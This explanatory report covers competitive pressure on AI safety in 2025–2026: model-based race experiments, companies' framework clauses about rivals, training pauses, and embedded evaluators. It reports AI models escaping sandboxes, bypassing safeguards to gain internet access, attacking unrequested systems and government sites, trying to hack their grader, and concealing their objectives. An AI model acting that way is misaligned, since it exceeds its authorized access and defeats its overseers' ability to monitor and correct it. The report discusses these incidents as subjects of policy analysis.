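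Each participant also decided alone, whereas a chief executive has to persuade a board, keep investors and staff, and think about regulators. Any of these groups could slow a company down, though investors who want growth and officials who worry about China could also push it to go faster. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that later experiments add monitoring, liability, commitments and coordinated slowdowns.

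### AI models in the same race

Such variations are much cheaper to run with AI models than with people. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Fernández Domingos and Han, seven language models each played the game against a copy of itself. Most were small, inexpensive models, with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 the main exceptions.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
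|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% | Maximum risk (two models), rival's last move (one) |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but the match is superficial because the model hardly responded to its rival. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost all the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. People barely reacted to this difference in risk, so Claude's play was closer than theirs to the best strategy given the payoffs.

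Individual people also varied far more than repeated runs of one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two patterns, each starting with a round in which both sides played Safe. Playing against a copy adds to this uniformity because two copies usually make the same choice. One copy therefore seldom falls behind the other, and the races show little about how a model would treat a rival unlike itself.

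Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, but only with the two small OpenAI models.

| Number of players | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less careful as the number of rivals grew. This is not a fair test of the theory that more competitors mean more danger, because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players. The players in a round share 4 points in proportion to their speed, and choosing Safe deducts 1 point from a player's share. Two players who both choose Safe therefore gain 1 point each, while five who all do so lose 0.2 each.

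In the larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when it was last. This looks like the catching-up behaviour that Fernández Domingos and Han describe. The pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, probably because the copies that played Unsafe most often reached the front.

Changing the description given to a model from the most cautious to the boldest raised its share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But people's own attitude to risk had almost no connection with how they played. An experiment that asks a model to act as a reckless executive will therefore mostly measure how the model interprets the word "reckless".

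Some models may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the position after a further move in only 22 per cent of cases and an expected payoff in 17 per cent. Larger models would probably do much better, but Pham and colleagues did not give them this test.

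Executives also have to weigh conflicting advice, which the game leaves out. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked five small or older models to move money between a company's divisions after hearing from four simulated senior managers who disagreed. The models usually produced workable plans but were worse at judging how bold to be. Some followed one adviser or ignored the company's earlier decisions. Stronger models might avoid these mistakes, but better judgement would not make them behave like the particular people who run AI companies.

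A more modest use of such models is to look for possibilities a researcher had not thought of. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers, investors, the media, a regulator and six AI companies, which divide their budgets each month between research, safety and products. Language models make the strategic decisions, and fixed rules determine how the market responds. Dave and colleagues treat the results as hypotheses for others to test, not as predictions. They also cite earlier research which found that language models playing such roles vary too little.

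### Role-playing exercises

Human role-players can negotiate, make threats and break promises, which players in the two-player race cannot do. In Intelligence Rising, a board game that academics have been developing since 2019, they play government leaders and company executives as AI advances. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a typical session, in which four teams represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and play with cards and dice for four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that people playing the online version tend to lose interest or answer emails. The same could be true of participants in other online experiments.

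Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. They report that the technology companies in these games usually end up racing. Players running companies stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. Players running governments sometimes use military force when they think they are falling behind, to stop the front-runner from deploying a transformative AI system.

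The role-playing game's most useful addition to the laboratory results is the gap between what companies tell governments and what they do. Participants in the two-player race could not make or break promises, but companies in the role-playing game can benefit from appearing careful while a regulator is watching. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, so players face political uncertainty as well as uncertainty about their rivals.

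The exercises provide much weaker evidence than an experiment would about how often companies would race. The designers built the game to explore an AI race, so races in it are not surprising. The findings rest on what facilitators observed in games that could each take a different course. There was no comparison group in which, for example, the companies could inspect each other's work. Players also know that nobody will suffer if their company causes a catastrophe.

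*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that during a simulated crisis governments depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them, and that international negotiations were too slow to help. It recommends arranging for developers and governments to share information regularly, and using public funding and government contracts as leverage to obtain more. A simulation can help officials discover what they would need to ask for before a crisis begins, but it cannot show how often a real developer would withhold something important.

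## What AI companies have promised and done about rivals

AI developers have stated some of their intentions about rivals in safety frameworks, published policies that set out the safeguards a developer requires at each level of capability. Competitors can read these frameworks and get some idea of what a developer will do if its rivals are less careful. Several of the largest developers have used their frameworks to avoid committing to a particular response.

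### Clauses about rivals in safety frameworks

| Company and policy | Version | How a rival's conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | February 2026 | Anthropic's duty to delay depends on whether it has a lead |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | February 2025 | Google DeepMind's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
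| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | February 2025 | Limits depend on what a model "uniquely" enables, so rivals' releases can loosen them |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | August 2025 | Some limits are test scores for xAI's own models, which do not move with rivals |

Companies revise these policies often, so the clauses from 2025 may have changed since.

To use its clause, OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has released such a system. It must then judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

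Meta's policy has a similar effect. Meta promised not to release a model that would substantially help attackers carry out certain catastrophic plans, and to stop developing one that would uniquely enable them. If a rival's model already makes such a plan possible, the promise to stop development no longer applies, because Meta's model would not be unique in enabling it. One of xAI's limits, by contrast, is that its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, whatever other companies' models do.

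Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In 2023 the company promised to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, with an exception for extreme emergencies such as reckless development by a rogue state. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

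The third version, from February 2026, dropped the promise to stop regardless of what rivals do. It separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. If the risk of catastrophe is serious and Anthropic is ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors were racing ahead, according to *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (Perrigo, 2026).

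### What the clauses do to incentives

An escape clause can make a company more willing to start out careful. In the assurance game, a developer needs less trust in its rival if it loses less by being careful while the rival races, and an escape clause limits that loss by letting the developer respond quickly. The clause may also deter the rival from cutting corners, because the rival can expect any advantage to shrink once the careful company responds. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model restrain each other in much the same way.

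The drawback is that the least careful company can lower everyone else's standards. Suppose five developers have a safety level of 0.8 and one drops to 0.2. If the other four have a clause like OpenAI's, they may all drop to just above 0.2. But the clause requires them to stay more protective than the rival, which prevents the undercutting that drives the 2013 race model. The decline therefore stops there unless the careless company lowers its safeguards again.

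OpenAI's condition about overall risk is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who can already get help from one unprotected model gains little from a second. But if AI systems can escape human control, each unsafe system adds a separate chance of disaster. If that chance is 10 per cent for each system and the systems fail independently, the total is 19 per cent with two systems and 27 per cent with three. A rival's recklessness is then a poor excuse for lowering safeguards, because a second unsafe system adds almost as much risk as the first.

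Anthropic's clause limits how much the company can lose by being careful. If it has a one-month lead and the safety work needs six months, the 2023 promise would have required a six-month pause, while the 2026 policy allows work to resume after one month. Anthropic also has to estimate its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to choose a low estimate. But a promise does little to reassure rivals if they expect the company to abandon it when keeping it would hurt the business. Anthropic's later weakening of the 2023 promise suggests that rivals would have been right to doubt it.

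Google DeepMind's clause has the same weakness as a conditional promise to pause, because every developer can wait for the others without breaking its promise.

### Shorter tests and late documents in 2025

The race models predict that competition will reduce safety testing, and there were reports of this in 2025. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025), a *Financial Times* investigation, found that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model before release. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing time.

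OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation could explain part of the reduction, since software can run thousands of standard tests overnight. Automated tests are less reassuring about dangers that nobody has written a test for yet, the kind that took two months to find in GPT-4.

Several companies also released models before publishing the documents that describe their safety tests, or without publishing them at all.

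| Model | Released in 2025 | Safety document | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March | Mid-April | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April | No separate system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July | August | An adviser said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities |

When a company publishes a safety report late, rivals cannot check how careful it has been while they decide how careful to be themselves, though the delay does not prove that the tests were late or poor. The replies from Google and OpenAI also show that a promise to publish a safety report for every major release is weaker than it appears if the company decides for itself which releases are major.

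None of this proves that competition was the cause. Companies also released models more often in 2025 than in 2023, and a small update to a familiar model may need less testing than a new one.

### July and August 2026: a request and a first pause

The first public steps towards a slower pace in 2026 came from employees. *Pacing the Frontier* has grown from 1,171 signatories to 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked for government help with pacing but did not promise to slow down themselves, so signing required almost no sacrifice from their companies.

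Critics accused the signatories of seeking regulatory capture, signalling virtue and being naive about China, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They also complained that the industry was asking Washington to halt work that companies could halt themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a better reason for signing, which was to create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A public statement can slightly reduce the mutual doubt that leads even cautious developers to race, though the signatories could not make commitments on behalf of their employers.

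OpenAI was the first of the companies to stop some of its work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that on 18 August the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered only some of the company's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

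OpenAI gave up two weeks of that training without asking its rivals to do the same. It was responding to a failure in its own systems, so a competitor that had not had one could think it had no reason to follow.

### 12 September: four companies in nine hours

By September Sam Altman wanted company. He had told OpenAI staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* on 11 September. (OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time and had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT plan.)

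Amodei made the first public call the next day. Berkowitz gives the sequence, in US Eastern time:

- **10 a.m.** Amodei publishes an essay calling for a slower pace.
- **11 a.m.** Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, who had stayed out of earlier calls to slow down, writes that "Dario is right."
- **12:30 p.m.** Altman agrees that "we need to pace the frontier."
- **7 p.m.** Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls the direction correct but says that the details need work.

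*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for pacing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet, and urged every developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

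Only one of the essay's three steps, Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, was unconditional. The second, common limits on the rate of progress, required the other companies to take part and democratic governments to help. The third required an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

The two later steps matter because of how much time Amodei hoped to gain. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger, but that democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers. By his estimate of that lead, companies in democratic countries could slow down by a year at most, and any longer delay would depend on China slowing down too.

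Rivals made similar statements within hours. Altman called embedded evaluators, the one firm commitment, a "great idea" and said OpenAI would accept them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Altman accepted that the shift would have downsides but thought they were worth it to maintain confidence in American developers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He had also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic, by contrast, went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion.

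David Sacks suspected a bid for regulatory capture. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. Both later took steps that partly met his challenge.

### 20 September to 1 October: OpenAI stops again

Eight days after the joint calls, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained internet access. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months.

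OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The pause therefore depended on OpenAI's own progress, not on what its rivals did. Under such a condition, a developer does not have to guess whether its rivals have really stopped, but they have no particular reason to stop either.

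The pause lasted eleven days. During it, on 28 September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance that against the danger of unauthorized behaviour. Customers also pay for persistence, so the decision delayed a product as well as research.

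On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The long-term goal is a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by the time training resumed, the company had cut off its frontier training runs' live internet access and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

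Anthropic kept releasing models after the pause, with Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In early November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI itself. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this finding with Amodei's call for a slower pace. The year-on-year comparison does not show whether Anthropic slowed down after September, but any slowdown started from a very fast pace.

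### 30 November: Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposals

Anthropic's delay was the first of these slowdowns that a company did not attribute to an incident. It postponed the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Amodei called the delay proactive in the passage that StanislavKrym reposted.

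Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model to January. The delay did not depend on rivals, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Anthropic did not pause smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Customers kept access to all existing models.

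Anthropic announced other measures in the same essay. It is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (the running of trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in recent months. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and limited the internal use of one frontier model pending further tests. The staff transfers may be the largest sacrifice, because those people would otherwise have been helping to develop more capable models, and the earlier transfers, at least, have no end date, unlike the six weeks.

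Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's movement in a newly listed share is poor evidence of how a delay affects a company's value, because other news may have caused it. But the rise does not support the fear that investors would immediately punish a company for slowing down.

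Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, which Amodei calls an experiment. He also wants a law that would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Only the longer wait therefore depends on a rule that binds rivals.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do. Amodei does not accept that Anthropic is on such a course, and much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous the technology is. Even so, the gap between 14 days and 60 roughly shows how much speed Anthropic is willing to give up alone and how much only with others.

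OpenAI published its own proposals later that day. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposals, these limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. In a commentary on the piece, Downes (2026) called this "a fancy" way of saying that there are no limits.

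Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models with lower perplexity are usually more capable. Developers would promise not to go below a certain score until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that such a limit would help, but less than other forms of pacing. Pachocki himself acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and that the measure misses progress made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could cheat, for example by training a very capable model never to use the letter Z, which would make it worse at predicting ordinary text but not much less capable.

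Because these limits would be shared, they also do not specify which company would act first. OpenAI had twice stopped training without waiting for others, but both times it was dealing with a problem of its own. When it proposed slowing down without such a problem, it proposed doing so collectively.

### Why six weeks may amount to two or three days

The AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days, which Lifland reports, comes from the group's model of AI takeoff, a period when AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The model projects when AI will reach certain milestones, and the estimate is how much later dangerous capabilities arrive with the delay than without it. The model's inputs are very uncertain, so its results vary widely.

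The six-week delay sets progress back by only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's researchers can still run smaller experiments and use existing models to help them. This is equivalent to slowing overall progress by about 5 to 7 per cent during the delay.

The same approach gives larger figures for the 14-day rule if Anthropic keeps to the rule throughout the takeoff. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to calculate the effect on superintelligence (ASI).

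| Measure | Milestone | Median or modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

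A waiting period has more effect than a single delay because it applies to each generation of models. Each new model starts speeding up research later, which delays the next one. The total delay is less than the sum of the waits, though, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström assumes six more generations before humans lose control and no progress during each 14-day wait, which gives 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure, which accounts for the continued work, is less than half of that.

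Amodei could reply that the estimate doesn't measure what he wanted the delay for, which was time to secure the next model before its weights existed. The delay provides at least six weeks for that, even if it barely changes the date of later dangers. The estimate also covers only the pretraining delay, not the transfer of more than 100 people out of capability work. But his larger argument was that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock calculate that the 14-day wait would provide about a tenth of a year, and a legally required 60-day wait about a third of a year.

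## Testing the models against what companies disclose

A company's decision to delay a model can fit several theories at once, so it helps to state each theory's predictions beforehand. The table covers four changes in a developer's situation. In the rows on staying ahead and stopping first, the company is a careful one that follows that advice.

| View | A rival draws close | The firm falls behind | Rivals' work becomes visible | A rule becomes likelier |
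|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition erodes safety | Cuts safety | Cuts safety, unless it sees that it can't win | Cuts safety if the race proves close, adds some if it doesn't | Adds safety if the rule binds everyone |
| Fear of a shared disaster | Slows down once level, if the danger is high enough | Races until level | Usually finds it easier to slow down | Slows down more readily if the rule exposes rivals' progress |
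| Staying ahead | Speeds up to protect its lead | Tries to regain the lead | Learns how long it can afford to pause | Backs rules that bind its rivals too |
| Stopping first | Pauses anyway, for a limited time | Resumes if nobody has followed | Keeps pausing if rivals stop | Pauses to encourage a rule for everyone |
| Prize against risk | Hurries if waiting means losing | Gambles if it can still win | Waits if rivals are waiting | Waits longer if unsafe release carries a penalty |
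| Expected regulation | Puts off safety work unless a rule is very likely | Puts off safety work unless a rule is very likely | Does more, because regulators can catch breaches | Invests early if it knows what the rule will require |

Most of these views imply that a firm that falls behind will hurry, so seeing one do so does little to distinguish between them. Their predictions differ most for a leader whose rival is catching up. The leader would cut its precautions if competition erodes safety, but it may slow down if it fears a shared disaster enough, because it has less of a lead to lose by waiting.

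To see which happens, an observer would have to know how close the leader thought its rival was and how much safety work the leader did before and after. Companies rarely publish either, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to it. Investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them, so a false statement there is riskier for the company than one in an essay. But companies also have a legal incentive to list too many risks, because they seldom get into trouble for listing one that never materializes. A long list of risks is therefore weak evidence that managers think any of them is likely.

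Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Before publication, the news site The State of AI had pointed out that if Anthropic described AI's dangers as its own staff do, plaintiffs' lawyers, short sellers and hostile senators could use the prospectus against the company.

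Anthropic's S-1 was frank in places. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities may therefore "advance more rapidly" than its ability to develop safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

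These statements support the race models' assumption that a company loses a lot by coming second. The models also predict that a company will cut back on safety when a rival is close, and the statements don't show Anthropic doing this.

The prospectus also contains evidence on how much a company loses by waiting. Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to computing power, according to Mills, and some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Suppose a company owes 10 a month for computing power and earns 12 a month with a new model but only 9 with the old one. Waiting turns a monthly profit of 2 into a loss of 1. If the company could cut its computing bill to 7 while it waited, it would still make 2. Long contracts can therefore make a pause more expensive, even if nobody intended that. Anthropic could still easily survive a short pause, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at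 $131 billion.

The prospectus complicates the simple model in which a careful company gains from regulation. Anthropic warned that its safety views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This had already happened to some extent. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A developer in that position may expect the government to punish some kinds of restraint.

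Anthropic also warned that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" because the models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and have become better at concealing their objectives. If that happens, a future safety report could look more reassuring because the tests have become less effective.

A prospectus covers the company's own payoffs much better than the public's. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. Accounting rules don't require a company to separate safety spending from other research, so investors can't tell from the accounts how much it spends on safety.

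Shareholders would also find it hard to vote for a faster pace. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, while a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board. The company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and its stated public benefit. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and keep staff. The founders' beliefs about danger probably matter more at Anthropic than at an ordinary company.

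Anthropic has reasons to describe itself differently to different audiences. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics accuse it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by stressing how dangerous they are. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus instead plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to make the company look like a normal business. An admission is most credible when it hurts the company with the audience it is addressing, so a warning to investors that safety may lag behind capability is more credible than a warning to the public that the next model is astonishingly powerful.

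### Safety reports, staff and scores

Other disclosures come closer to measuring safety work, but companies have more freedom to choose what goes into them.

| Evidence | What it reveals | What it hides | What shapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports | Which dangers a company tested for, and some results | Tests it did not run, and internal use before release | A few transparency laws, and the wish to reassure customers |
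| Published safety research | Methods that rivals can copy | Failed projects, and whether the company uses the methods itself | Recruitment and reputation |
| Staff and computing shares | What a company gives up for safety | Usually the total, and what counts as safety | Almost no legal duty |
| Independent scorecards | How companies compare on the same questions | Anything companies keep private | The graders' priorities |

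The number of employees doing safety work is hard to interpret without a total. The roughly 100 employees Anthropic is moving to safety work would be a fifth of a group of 500 but only a twentieth of a group of 2,000. It also matters what a company counts as safety work. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably is working on alignment and also improving the product, so a company could report more safety work without slowing development.

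In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on research into controlling superintelligent AI. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) reports, based on about half a dozen sources, that the team never received anything close to this and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Outsiders learned about the shortfall only because people talked to a journalist.

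Scorecards make companies easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies on 33 indicators in its *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep AI from escaping human control. Such grades reflect a combination of what a company does, how much it publishes, and what the graders care about. They may also have little effect on the company. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, reports that one outside safety grade for Anthropic fell to 1.7 in October 2025 and that the company's value then rose by more than $900 billion.

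### Whether companies keep their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure compliance directly in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 into a detailed checklist and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

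A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would get the same score as one with none. The study also has no comparison group of similar companies that made no promises. It can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, or whether competition made companies break them.

Compliance is also a misleading measure when companies can rewrite their promises. When Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to pause, it introduced a roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding, so missing one wouldn't count as breaking a promise. If a company kept six of ten strict promises, then replaced them with five loose ones and kept them all, its compliance score would rise from 60 to 100 per cent even if it did less safety work.

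Evidence on the timing of releases is even weaker because several things besides pressure from rivals could explain the shorter tests of 2025. To isolate the effect of competition, a researcher would have to compare how similar models were tested when a rival was close and when it was far behind. Neither the compliance scores nor the reports of shorter tests comes close to providing that comparison.

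### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator can see what a company leaves out of its reports, including training runs and unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting such evaluators in autumn 2026, on different terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | Mid-November |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
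| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The terms come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Rivals learn nothing from an evaluator until it publishes. Suppose a company secretly breaks a promise to slow down and would normally release the resulting model 17 weeks later. An evaluator notices after two weeks, spends six weeks on a report and agrees to delay publication by four weeks. Rivals then find out after 12 weeks, only five weeks before the model's normal release date. If the evaluator instead confirmed every week that the company was keeping to its stated pace, a missing confirmation would alert rivals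 within about three weeks.

This shorter message would also be safer in some respects. Rivals would quickly learn from it that a company had sped up, which firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to know. They would learn little about how capable the company's AI systems were, and in the 2013 model such information can make a close race more dangerous. The company would also have less reason to redact the message.

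METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models suggests that outside evaluators can reveal something about internal progress. Rivals could learn from the estimate roughly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not what its next model could do. METR now works inside both companies, so it could apply the same measures to each.

The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that the arrangement will stay independent. His main objection, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is that bank supervisors, on whom Amodei models the evaluators, are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who pays the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who earned a fifth of that for similar work would eventually apply for one of those jobs. Karpf expects the evaluators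 to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

This is a serious objection to relying on evaluators to stop a dangerous project. It is weaker if they only have to let rivals know when a company speeds up, since that doesn't require the power to stop anything. A company could withdraw their access, but rivals would probably notice and suspect the reason. The greater danger is that evaluators stay at the company but see less, or grow reluctant to publish bad news about a company they hope to join. Amodei has proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would address part of Karpf's objection.

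### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

Anthropic's decision in November to put off pretraining is a useful case because the company acted alone and gave its reasons. At least five explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

**Concern about danger.** This is Amodei's explanation, and several details fit it. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. It may also have had a reason for concern that it had not yet made public. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours were circulating that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If Anthropic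 already knew about such weaknesses in November, it had good reason to make its next model harder to steal.

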